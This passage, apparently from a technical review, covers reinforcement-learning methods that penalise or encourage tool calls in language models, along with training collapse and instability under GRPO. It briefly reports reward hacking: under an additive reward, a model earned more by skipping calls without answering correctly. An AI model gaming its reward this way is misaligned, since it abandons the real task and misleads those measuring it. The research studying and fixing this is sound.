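| The model searches elsewhere and ignores a useful clue | 41.5% | 73.7% |

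In one attempt, the 9-billion-parameter model made 20 calls, only 5 of which advanced the task. Six of its searches returned a link to the table it needed, but it never opened the link and ran out of calls without answering.

These labels depend partly on hindsight, because a sensible search that finds nothing looks unnecessary afterwards. The error rates don't show that waste causes wrong answers, since a model that can't solve a problem will probably repeat itself more. But they do show that counting calls isn't enough, because a count treats a repeated search the same as a productive one.

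### Charging more than the shortest success

Zeng and colleagues deducted a flat 0.05 for each call. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Acting Less is Reasoning More!*, instead compare each rollout with the fewest calls that have led to a correct answer on the same question. They call the method OTC-PO (Optimal Tool Call-controlled Policy Optimization). It multiplies the answer reward by a factor for efficiency:

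$$r = r_{\text{tool}} \cdot r_{\text{answer}}$$

A wrong answer gets zero reward no matter how few tool calls the model made. The researchers first tried adding the two rewards, but the model then got more reward by making fewer calls without answering correctly, because a wrong answer with no calls still received the full efficiency reward.

In the GRPO version, m is the number of calls in the rollout and n is the smallest number in any correct rollout so far. The factor, slightly simplified, is

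$$r_{\text{tool}} = \begin{cases} \cos\!\left(\dfrac{m\pi}{2m+c}\right) & \text{if } n = 0 \\[2ex] \sin\!\left(\dfrac{m\pi}{m+n}\right) & \text{if } n > 0 \end{cases}$$

where c is the maximum number of calls. A rollout that matches the record gets a factor of 1, and each further call lowers it. With a maximum of four calls, a correct rollout earns:

| Calls in the rollout | Record is 0 calls | Record is 1 call | Record is 2 calls |
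|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | | |
| 1 | 0.87 | 1.00 | |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.87 |

The empty cells can't occur, because a correct rollout with fewer calls would lower the record. If the record is zero and the model solves the question without tools half the time, one call increases the expected reward only if it raises the success rate above 58%, and four calls can't increase the expected reward even if the model always succeeds. The PPO version has no groups to compare, so it always uses the cosine formula, as if the record were zero.

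Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models to use a search engine, and mathematics versions of them to run code. The table gives accuracy, with calls per question in parentheses:

| Model and test | Answer reward only | OTC-PO |
|---|---|---|
| 7B with search, Natural Questions (PPO) | 44.9% (3.3) | 44.6% (1.0) |
| 7B with search, HotpotQA (PPO) | 38.0% (3.7) | 38.3% (1.5) |
| 3B with search, Natural Questions (PPO) | 40.3% (1.7) | 35.5% (1.0) |
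| 7B with code, AIME 2024 (GRPO) | 36.7% (2.1) | 36.7% (0.7) |
| 7B with code, AIME 2025 (GRPO) | 26.7% (2.1) | 23.3% (0.8) |
| 1.5B with code, AIME 2024 (GRPO) | 23.3% (2.2) | 20.0% (1.1) |

The largest reduction in tool calls was 68.3%, in the top row, with almost no loss of accuracy. The accuracy differences on AIME are one problem each. The 3-billion-parameter search model lost almost five points with PPO but gained four with GRPO. The search results may overstate the effect of the reward, because the researchers also changed the prompt to tell the model to search only when necessary. They didn't change the mathematics prompt, and calls still fell by half to two thirds.

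The main measure, tool productivity, is the number of correct answers divided by the number of tool calls. It rose by up to 215.4%, but it doesn't show whether a model has stopped calling its tool. A model that answers 20% of questions correctly with 0.01 calls per question would score 20, compared with 0.43 for the best model in the top row.

### When the calls stop

Ye and colleagues reimplemented OTC-PO and used it to train Qwen3.5 models of 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters. The models could make up to 20 calls per rollout to search the web, fetch pages, run Python and read files. After step 300, the largest model's call count fell to 0.01 per rollout. In a longer, 1,000-step run, it again stopped calling tools, and its success rate in training also fell. The two smaller models kept making calls.

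The collapse was hard to predict from GAIA scores. A version of the 27-billion-parameter model saved before the collapse scored 52.1% on GAIA with 5.6 calls per question, compared with 51.3% and 10.7 calls before training. But on 2WikiMultiHopQA, a set of factual questions, the same version scored 66.8%, down from about 80% before training, and made 2.1 calls per question, down from 6.8.

Ye and colleagues point to two weaknesses. One is that the standard for "few calls" comes from the model's own rollouts, so it moves as the model changes. In OTC-PO, the standard is the fewest calls in any correct rollout so far, so it can only fall. Suppose a question usually takes three searches, and no correct rollout has used fewer. A correct rollout with three searches earns a reward of 1. If the model then guesses the answer correctly once without searching, a correct rollout with three searches earns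 0.59 from then on, with a maximum of four calls. This happens even if the model would guess right only once in 20 attempts.

This alone shouldn't stop the model from searching. If three searches lead to the right answer 60% of the time, the average reward is 0.35, compared with 0.05 for guessing. But the penalty discourages searching on questions the model often answers from memory, and the model can then start searching less on other questions too. GRPO's standardization probably adds to this, because in a group of correct answers it turns even a small difference in call penalties into full-sized advantages.

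The other weakness, which also slows early training, is that the model can't learn to call tools from a group of rollouts that contains no tool calls. All rollouts in such a group have the same efficiency factor, so their rewards can differ only because of their answers. At an average of 0.01 calls per rollout, at least 92% of groups of eight contain no calls. This is a better explanation of why the calls don't return than of why they disappeared.

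It's unclear whether larger models are more prone to this, because Ye and colleagues trained the 27-billion-parameter model with a higher learning rate (0.00001) than the smaller ones (0.000006). Wang and colleagues, whose models had at most 7 billion parameters, found that their method substantially delayed an early collapse in GRPO training. Fang and Sun note that the original code for OTC-PO isn't public, so details of the reimplementation may also matter.

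### A fixed budget and a charge for missing evidence

Ye and colleagues' method, CARE-PO, keeps GRPO but sets the standard for each task before training begins. They start from an existing successful attempt, usually a long one. A language model reduces it to the essential steps, and the number of steps becomes the task's budget. The model also lists the evidence those steps have to find, such as a name or a date. The final training set contained 300 tasks. Their budgets were 3 to 5 calls, while the original solutions had taken 7 to 12.

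The reward multiplies a score for the result by a factor for efficiency:

$$R = \big[c + (1-c)\,b\,E\big]\cdot\big[1 + 0.5\tanh\big(\gamma(1-u)\big)\big], \qquad u = \frac{S}{B} + (1-E)$$

Here c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and E is the share of the listed evidence that turned up in the tool outputs. S is the number of calls, with exact repeats counted twice, and B is the budget. The cost u therefore rises with each call and with each missing piece of evidence. The constant b gives a wrong answer some credit for the evidence it found, and γ sets how steeply the reward falls as the cost rises. With a budget of four calls, γ = 1 and b = 0.2, the rewards are:

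| Rollout | Cost u | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 2 calls, all the evidence | 0.5 | 1.23 |
| Correct, 4 calls, all the evidence | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Correct, 2 calls, half the evidence | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Correct, no calls, no evidence | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Correct, 10 calls, all the evidence | 2.5 | 0.55 |
| Wrong, 4 calls, all the evidence | 1.0 | 0.20 |
| Wrong, no calls, no evidence | 1.0 | 0 |

In CARE-PO, a lucky guess earns the same reward as a correct answer that used its whole tool-call budget, and it leaves the standard for later rollouts unchanged. In OTC-PO, with a maximum of four calls, the guess earns 1 and can reduce the reward for a correct four-call rollout to 0.5. CARE-PO also gives a wrong answer more reward if the rollout searched and found something than if it gave up immediately, so the model can still learn to search from a group of rollouts that all fail.

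To deal with groups in which all rollouts behave alike, the method adds the task's original successful attempt to every group as a ninth member. If all eight rollouts fail without finding any evidence and the added attempt took ten calls, the rewards are eight zeros and 0.55, which gives the added attempt an advantage of +2.83 and the failures −0.35 each. Training then makes the successful searches more likely, although the model didn't produce them. If the added attempt scores below the group's average, the method sets its advantage to zero, so training never discourages it.

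However, the added ninth attempt also reinforces not calling a tool on questions the model can already answer without one. If all eight rollouts answer correctly without a call, each earns 1.00 and the added attempt earns 0.55. The eight then get an advantage of +0.35, whereas plain GRPO would give them zero.

The researchers also put a "low" or "high" effort tag in most training prompts and varied the reward to match. Near the budget, a call costs 2.25 times as much under the low tag as under the high one, so users can later choose between two settings of the same model. These are the results on GAIA's 165 validation questions, averaged over three test runs, with calls per question in parentheses:

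| Qwen3.5 | Untrained | OTC-PO | CARE-PO, low | CARE-PO, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 27.5% (8.3) | 28.1% (4.1) | 31.9% (5.0) | 31.9% (7.6) |
| 9B | 40.2% (8.3) | 40.6% (5.0) | 39.8% (3.4) | 43.8% (4.4) |
| 27B | 51.3% (10.7) | 52.1% (5.6) | 57.4% (5.2) | 54.7% (6.1) |

The OTC-PO figures for the largest model come from the version saved before the collapse. With CARE-PO, all three models kept calling tools throughout training. In a 1,000-step run, the 27-billion-parameter model settled at about three calls per rollout.

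More than half of the reduction in calls came from fewer attempts reaching the limit of 20 calls. The untrained 9-billion-parameter model used all 20 in 15.6% of its attempts and got almost all of those wrong. With the low tag, only 1.4% of attempts used all 20. But the language model that judged the calls rated about a fifth of the removed ones as necessary.

Losing necessary calls made the 9-billion-parameter model less accurate on tasks outside its training. Ye and colleagues tested the models on four sets of factual questions, most of which take two steps to answer. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the 9B model's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 63.2% with the low tag and to 70.4% with the high one. Its accuracy also fell on the other three sets. OTC-PO scored 70.6% on 2WikiMultiHopQA and had the best combined score for accuracy and calls on all four sets at this size. On Bamboogle, the 9B model averaged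 half a call per question with the low tag, so it answered at least half of the questions without searching. With CARE-PO, the 27B model's accuracy didn't change significantly, and the 4B model's didn't fall significantly.

The researchers explain that two-step questions involve few unnecessary calls, so a model that has learned to cut calls soon cuts useful ones. The 9B model had also reduced its calls the most. Late in training, fewer than 2% of its rollouts made no calls, but it still skipped searches on other questions.

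The experiments don't show which part of CARE-PO prevents the collapse, because the researchers didn't train a model without the fixed budget or without the ninth group member. When they removed the penalty for missing evidence at 9B, accuracy hardly changed and calls rose from 3.4 to 4.0 per question, so the penalty wasn't what kept that model calling tools. But 9B is a weak test, because OTC-PO didn't collapse at that size either. CARE-PO also needs a checkable answer and a successful attempt for every training task, and such attempts may not exist for new kinds of work.

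### Charging only for calls on easier questions

Fang and Sun avoid this preparation by estimating each question's difficulty from the share of wrong answers in its group. Their method, AdaTIR, charges for calls only if that share is below 0.8, and only in correct rollouts. The charge for N calls out of a maximum of four is

$$\lambda \sin\!\left(\frac{\pi}{2}\cdot\frac{N}{4}\right)$$

which comes to 0.38λ, 0.71λ, 0.92λ and λ for one to four calls. The first call costs the most, so the charge mainly discourages starting to use the tool. "Easier" is a broad category here, because it includes any question that more than a fifth of the group answers correctly.

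Subtracting this charge from the answer reward would bring back the standardization problem. When every rollout is correct, those with more calls than average get negative advantages, which Fang and Sun call sign reversal. Like Lin and Xu, they therefore leave the answer reward alone and change the advantage. They standardize correctness and call charges separately, and limit how far the second can move the first:

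$$A = A_{\text{correct}} + 0.9\cdot\mathrm{clip}\big(A_{\text{calls}},\; -0.99\,|A_{\text{correct}}| - \eta,\; 0.99\,|A_{\text{correct}}| + \eta\big)$$

The added term applies only to correct rollouts, and η is a positive constant. Suppose four of eight rollouts are correct, with zero, one, two and four calls. Ignoring η, they get these advantages:

| Calls in the correct rollout | A for calls, before the limit | Final advantage |
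|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.70 | 1.63 |
| 1 | −0.33 | 0.71 |
| 2 | −1.20 | 0.11 |
| 4 | −1.99 | 0.11 |

All four remain positive, so training never treats a correct answer in this group as a failure. The size of the penalty, λ, has no effect because standardizing removes it.

When every answer in the group is correct, A_correct is zero, and without the constant η the term for calls would vanish, as it does in Lin and Xu's method. With η, the model still learns a little about making fewer calls on its easiest questions. But a correct rollout with many calls can get a slightly negative advantage on these questions, so the method limits sign reversal without ruling it out.

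Fang and Sun trained two Qwen2.5 models with the ReTool recipe and compared AdaTIR with plain GRPO. Each accuracy is an average over 16 attempts per question, with calls in parentheses:

| Test | 3B, GRPO | 3B, AdaTIR | 7B, GRPO | 7B, AdaTIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5% (1.2) | 87.1% (0.2) | 91.0% (0.8) | 92.8% (0.02) |
| AMC 2023 | 60.2% (2.0) | 58.0% (1.4) | 74.7% (1.4) | 72.3% (1.0) |
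| AIME 2024 | 26.3% (2.5) | 29.2% (1.6) | 33.8% (2.0) | 37.1% (1.5) |
| AIME 2025 | 24.2% (2.6) | 23.8% (2.0) | 27.1% (2.0) | 27.3% (1.6) |

On GSM8K's grade-school problems, the 7-billion-parameter model practically stopped using Python, and its accuracy went up. A call count near zero is therefore a failure only when the model also stops calling on questions where the tool would help. The same model still averaged about 1.5 calls on the much harder AIME problems. However, the small losses on AMC 2023, a contest of intermediate difficulty, suggest that the penalty for calls may also have removed some useful ones.

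AdaTIR's measure of difficulty changes with the model, as the record in OTC-PO does, but it can move in both directions. As the model improves, more questions count as easier, and tool calls on them are penalized. If the model stops calling tools and starts failing, questions count as harder again and the penalty disappears, but GRPO still can't reinforce tool calls until a rollout includes a successful one.

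## Why training can swing back and forth

A penalty on tool use that switches on and off depending on the model's success, like AdaTIR's, could in principle make tool use fall, rise and fall again. Researchers often describe training with tools as unstable, but that term covers several patterns with different causes.

### Telling the patterns apart

| Pattern | Tool-use rate | Accuracy | Likely effect of smaller training steps |
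|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging | Rises and falls repeatedly, by more than the noise | Also rises and falls, often with a delay | Smaller swings, if overshooting causes them |
| Steady drift | Moves one way, then levels off | May rise, fall or stay level | The same drift, only slower |
| Sudden collapse | Holds steady, then drops to almost zero within a few steps | Often drops at the same time | A later collapse, or none |
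| Noise | Jumps around a constant level | Jumps around a constant level | Little change |

Steady drift is common. *OpenThinkIMG* (2025) reports a model with image tools that averaged about 0.63 calls per question at the start of reinforcement learning. The average fell quickly, then leveled off between 0.10 and 0.12 after 250 to 300 steps. Tool use fell similarly in Kim and colleagues' plain training run, while accuracy rose. The 27-billion-parameter model that Ye and colleagues trained with OTC-PO is an example of collapse.

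Noise can look like swinging because many papers track accuracy on the 30 problems of a single AIME exam. If a model solves each problem 40% of the time and attempts each once, its score typically varies by about 9 points between identical tests, so a curve that moves between 35% and 45% may come from a model that isn't changing. With 32 attempts per problem, the variation falls to about 1.6 points.

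### Why a fixed sum of rewards can't go in circles

It seems natural that two competing rewards would take turns winning, but a fixed sum of them can't produce this by itself. Suppose every correct answer earns 1 and every rollout with a call earns b. The average reward is

$$J = A + b\,q$$

where A is the accuracy and q the tool-use rate. Both depend on the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. If each update takes a tiny step in exactly the direction in which J rises fastest, then over time

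$$\frac{dJ}{dt} = |\nabla J|^2 \ge 0$$

Training therefore keeps raising J, the sum of the rewards, until no small change improves it. The model can't go in a circle, however strongly the rewards conflict, because it would have to return to earlier parameters, where J was lower.

The tool-use rate can still change direction, falling while most calls fail and rising once the model has learned to make better ones. Accuracy can also fall, but only if the tool-use bonus makes up for the loss. With b = 0.1, each point of accuracy lost requires a rise of at least 10 points in the tool-use rate, so accuracy can never drop more than 10 points below an earlier value. If accuracy and tool use fall together, competition between the two rewards can't be the only cause.

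GRPO doesn't climb J itself, because it divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. With an answer reward of 1 or 0, this doesn't change the conclusion. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that a group of G rollouts with k correct ones changes the model by

$$\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}\,(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-)$$

The term in parentheses is the direction that makes the correct rollouts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. The factor in front is the standard deviation. For a group of eight, it is 0.5 with four correct rollouts, 0.33 with one or seven, and zero when all have the same result. In large groups, the updates climb the average over all questions of

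$$2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$$

where p is the chance of a correct answer. This is still one fixed objective, so small exact steps can't cycle. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) reaches the same conclusion for groups of any size, with a different function of p.

The function gives extra weight to very hard and very easy questions, so average accuracy can fall while the objective rises. If accuracy falls from 50% to 40% on one question and rises from 1% to 5% on another, average accuracy drops from 25.5% to 22.5%, but the objective increases because the gain on the hard question counts for more.

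### Where the argument stops holding

With a tool bonus, a group can have more than two possible rewards, so the standard deviation depends on how the model earns its reward as well as how much it earns. On a single question, the update still raises the average reward. But training adjusts one set of parameters for thousands of questions, and when each question's update is divided by its own changing standard deviation, there is generally no single quantity that all the updates increase. Cycles are therefore mathematically possible, but not guaranteed.

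Standardization also changes the balance between the two rewards from group to group, which is probably why Lin and Xu's training with an early-code reward collapsed. A method called GDPO, described in *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026), standardizes each reward separately and then adds the results. In the earlier GRPO examples, a bonus of 0.1 separated two correct rollouts by 0.19 in a mixed group and by 2 in an all-correct one. With GDPO and a weight of 0.1 on the bonus, the gaps are 0.23 and 0.20 before a final rescaling of the whole batch.

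*GDPO* (2026) compares the methods on ToolRL's tool-calling task, with one reward for correct calls and one for format. Over five runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, GDPO consistently reached higher values on both rewards. GRPO without the division improved correctness just as much but failed to converge on format. The comparison covers only final scores, so it doesn't show whether separate standardization prevents swings.

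Some rewards also use a standard that changes as the model changes. The group average is one, but it does no harm, because the advantages in a group add up to zero and subtracting the same number from every reward changes nothing. OTC-PO's record can only push tool use down, so swings are easier to imagine with AdaTIR's measure of difficulty.

### A toy case of overshooting

A bonus that switches off when tool use reaches a target, such as the curiosity bonus, seems likely to cause swings. Su, Wang and colleagues (2025) used one in *Pixel Reasoner* to stop a 7-billion-parameter model from giving up its image tools, which they call a "learning trap". They measured the tool-use rate separately for each question and also penalized rollouts with too many calls.

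For a target h and a strength c, this bonus has the same effect as adding a fixed term to the objective:

$$-\frac{c}{2}\,\max(0,\,h-q)^2$$

The bonus term is most negative when the model never calls the tool, and it rises to zero at the target call rate. The bonus is therefore also part of a single fixed objective, and small steps along the exact gradient settle at that objective's peak, but large steps can overshoot it.

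The following case is an illustration, not a model of a real run. Let calls succeed 5 percentage points less often than text, and set c = 0.5 and h = 0.3. Each update changes the tool-use rate by a gain g times the difference between the bonus and the disadvantage:

$$q_{\text{new}} = q + g\,\big(0.5\max(0.3-q,\,0) - 0.05\big)$$

The bonus exactly offsets the disadvantage at q = 0.20. Starting from 0.10, the rate develops like this:

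| Gain | Start | Update 1 | Update 2 | Update 3 | Update 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.175 | 0.188 | 0.194 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.175 | 0.213 | 0.194 |
| 4.4 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.10 |

With a gain of 1, the rate approaches 0.20 from below. With a gain of 3, it overshoots each time, but the distance from 0.20 halves with every update. With a gain of 4.4, the first update carries it past the target to a rate where the bonus is zero, and the disadvantage then pushes it all the way back. This exact alternation depends on the starting point. Starting from 0.21, the swings grow by a fifth with each update until the rate crosses 0.3, and then it moves irregularly between about 0.08 and 0.34.

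A real update could hardly more than triple the chance of a call, from 0.10 to 0.32, because GRPO's limit removes the incentive to raise a token's probability by more than about a fifth in one update. Delay could produce similar swings with much smaller steps. With a gain of 0.4, the tool-use rate in the toy model settles smoothly, but if the bonus depended on the rate eight updates earlier, it would keep swinging.

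Sampling noise makes the tool-use rate move irregularly and can also shift the level where it settles. Suppose training estimates the rate from eight rollouts. A rollout with a call then gets a bonus of 0.0875 if no other rollout made one, 0.025 if one other did, and nothing if more did. At a true rate of 0.20, the average bonus is about 0.03 instead of the intended 0.05, because each call raises the estimate and so reduces its own bonus. The rate would settle near 0.10.

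### A loop between accuracy and tool calls

GRPO can create a similar balance when the reward includes a tool bonus, because the bonus alone determines the advantages in groups where every rollout gets the same answer reward. In *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, He, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured how common such groups were while training models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics without tools. With eight rollouts per group, the share ranged from 28% for the largest model to 45% for the smallest. Bay and Yearick calculate 44% for the same group size from the measured difficulty of about 216,000 problems. In one 1.5-billion-parameter model that He and colleagues examined more closely, 24.8% of the groups were all wrong and 15.2% were all correct.

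These runs had no tool bonus, so the model learned nothing from the uniform groups. Across 245 training runs, those with a higher share of uniform groups in the first 100 steps tended to have lower final accuracy, and that share explained 62% of the variation in final accuracy. But the runs differed in model size and problem difficulty, and a weak model on hard problems will have both many all-wrong groups and a low score.

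He and colleagues' remedy is to add made-up rewards when calculating the group's mean and standard deviation. In the simplest case, adding one reward of 0.5 gives each rollout in an all-correct group an advantage of +0.35, and adding one of 0.1 gives each rollout in an all-wrong group an advantage of −0.35. The remedy raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on a set of competition problems from 58.6% to 67.2%. In training with tools, it would also discourage every tool call in an all-wrong group, including sensible ones.

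Now add a bonus of 0.001 for each rollout with a call, and take a question that the model always solves in text but solves only 70% of the time with a tool. On the plain sum of rewards, a call averages 0.701 and text 1, so training should eliminate the calls. GRPO does something else. If one rollout in eight makes a call and succeeds, all eight are correct, only the bonus separates them, and the call gets an advantage of +2.65. If it fails, it gets −2.65. Since it succeeds more often than it fails, GRPO encourages it on average:

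| Rollouts with a call, out of 8 | Chance that all eight are correct | Average advantage of a call |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | +1.06 |
| 2 | 49% | +0.22 |
| 3 | 34% | −0.05 |
| 4 | 24% | −0.14 |

Training may move in a loop. When accuracy is high, the bonus dominates, and tool calls spread to questions where they hurt. More groups then contain a wrong answer, so the answer reward takes over and discourages those calls. Accuracy recovers, and the bonus dominates again.

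The swings need not continue. In this example, the push on the tool-use rate is zero at about 36%, where accuracy is 89%. If the rate moves smoothly, it stops there. Sustained swings need large steps or a delay, for example if the model learns a habit of calling tools on easy questions and that habit takes a while to cause errors on others. Methods that limit the tool term when all answers are correct, as Lin and Xu's does, would break the loop at the start.

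Experiments support parts of this account. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026), which studies models that operate phone apps, shows that advantages shrink towards zero during GRPO training, most severely when nearly every rollout succeeds. *Pixelis* (2026) reports that a curiosity reward alone made the model use tools more often, but also made its sequences of calls less stable, as it kept switching between tools.

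Kim and colleagues' bonus raised the tool-use rate to 100%, and it stayed there until the run ended. Ma and colleagues added a bonus of 0.1 for correct answers with a call. The model called the tool much more, but training still reduced the harm from the tool more reliably than it increased the gains. Neither result shows errors driving calls back down and the bonus then raising them again, so the full loop remains a hypothesis. Researchers could test it by recording the share of all-correct groups along with accuracy and tool use during a run. If the hypothesis is right, the all-correct share should peak first, followed by the tool-use rate and then by the errors.

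### Erratic training with only an answer reward

Some of the clearest swings come from runs with no bonus for calling tools. *SimpleTIR* (Xue, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5 base models with 7 and 32 billion parameters to solve mathematics problems with Python, without a warm start. The 7-billion-parameter model trained smoothly with one turn per problem, but with several turns its accuracy became erratic and its gradients, which set the size and direction of each update, repeatedly spiked. The project's first report (Xue, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) also describes irregular response lengths and an unstable share of responses with code.

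One explanation for the problem is that the interpreter's output can look unlike the text the model learned from. After reading it, the model more often picks tokens that it gives a very low probability. This strange text becomes part of the input for the next turn, so the effect builds up. In one example, the fourth turn was nonsense.

Unlikely tokens can cause very large updates because GRPO's limit works on only one side. For a rollout with a negative advantage, the formula doesn't cap the ratio ρ from above. If an unlikely token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.001 during an update, ρ is 10. Xue and colleagues also derive a factor for the size of the gradient, where c is the chosen token and the sum covers all possible tokens:

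$$\sqrt{1 - 2P(c) + \sum_j P(j)^2}$$

If the model gives one token a probability of 95% and spreads the rest thinly over the others, the factor is about 0.05 when the model picks that token and 1.38 when it picks one with a probability of 0.1%.

Their remedy looks for void turns, which contain neither a complete program nor a final answer. If a rollout has one, the whole rollout stays out of the update. They compared this with other remedies, taking each one's best score within 1,000 steps:

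| Training of the 7-billion-parameter model | AIME 2024 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training with several turns | 20.8% | 73.1% |
| Ignore the least likely tokens | 23.3% | 72.8% |
| Ignore the tokens with the highest ratios | 26.3% | 75.0% |
| Stop at a void turn but keep the rollout | 26.1% | 77.3% |
| Remove rollouts with a void turn | 50.5% | 88.4% |

Removing the rollouts that contained a void turn helped far more than anything else. The two versions that act directly on unlikely tokens hardly helped, which doesn't fit the explanation well. Xue and colleagues reply that the thresholds are hard to tune and that these versions still penalize good early turns when a later turn fails. That second problem may matter more than the size of the gradients. Rollouts with a void turn rarely succeed, so keeping them teaches the model to avoid long exchanges with the tool and answer in a single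 turn.

*Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning* (Bai, Min and colleagues, AAAI 2026) also attributes the swings to unfamiliar tool output, and adds two other causes. The usual software runs code only after the model writes a marker for the output, so reasoning can end early if the model omits the marker. A fixed limit on calls can also make all the responses alike. The method runs every complete code block, masks the output, and raises the limit from two calls to four during training.

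With this method, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model's reward rose steadily, and the model scored 42.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 38.8% when the limit stayed at two. The share of programs that ran without errors rose for about 100 steps and then declined while the reward kept rising, so a reversal in one curve doesn't necessarily mean that training is going badly.

The advice on randomness is less clear. An earlier version of the work, by Bai, Min and colleagues (2025), recommends switching off the entropy bonus because more randomness amplifies the noise from the tool, but the conference version says training used the bonus. Both versions report the same scores for the 7-billion-parameter model, so one description is probably wrong.

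### Collapses with warning signs

In *RAGEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), models with 0.5 billion parameters played simple games over several turns. They chose moves instead of calling programs, but they alternated between text and feedback in the same way. In two of the games, performance improved early in training and then collapsed. In one, the model at first reasoned in varied ways about which option to choose, but later repeated the same phrases whatever the situation. Wang and colleagues call this the Echo Trap.

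The spread of rewards often narrowed before training collapsed. In one PPO run on a game about crossing a frozen lake, the standard deviation of the rewards dropped sharply at step 40, while the model was performing almost perfectly. The average reward collapsed at step 90, when the gradients also spiked. Training only on the questions with the most varied rewards helped. With PPO, keeping the top 75% of questions delayed the collapse in this game from step 100 to step 140, and keeping the top 50% prevented it. The same filtering helped GRPO only modestly.

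Training can also stall without collapsing when a model's behavior varies too little. Zhong, Zhai and colleagues (2026) argue in *RC-GRPO* that a warm start on perfect examples makes a model's rollouts so alike that GRPO has little to compare. During the warm start, they taught the model to recognize prompt markers for high and low quality, then mixed the two markers within each group of rollouts. On a test of tool calls over several turns, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 85.0%, compared with 48.75% after an ordinary warm start and GRPO. Most of the gain came from the new warm start, which reached 73.75% with ordinary GRPO.

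Hao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It*, found a collapse in the tokens that mark a tool call. They trained two small models on 300 tasks from BFCL that require several tool calls. After training with GRPO alone, the success rate fell from 3.5% to 0% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 12.5% to 1.5% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model.

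The smaller model's outputs fell into four states: valid tool calls, ordinary answers, polluted text with misplaced markers, and collapsed outputs. Early outputs were valid calls and ordinary answers. Misplaced markers then began to appear in the answers, and finally most outputs collapsed to only the marker that opens a call, followed by the marker that ends the turn. Once every rollout looks like this, all the rewards are equal and GRPO has nothing to reinforce, which may be why the model doesn't recover.

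The collapsed model could still call tools in another format. On another benchmark, which has its own format, it scored 24.75%, compared with 26.0% before training. On the same kind of test in the training format, its score fell from 31.6% to 0%. Training had evidently damaged the model's use of particular markers more than its ability to choose a tool.

A warm start didn't reliably prevent the collapse. The 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 20% after a warm start, then 0% after reinforcement learning. Alternating between reinforcement learning and supervised training on questions where every rollout had failed worked better, and the smaller model scored 20.0% and the larger 23.25%. But it also tied the models more closely to the training format. In the other benchmark's format, the smaller model now scored 8.75%, well below its untrained score. A smaller learning rate didn't help here either,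 since 0.000001 reduced the gains and 0.00001 worked better with the alternating method.
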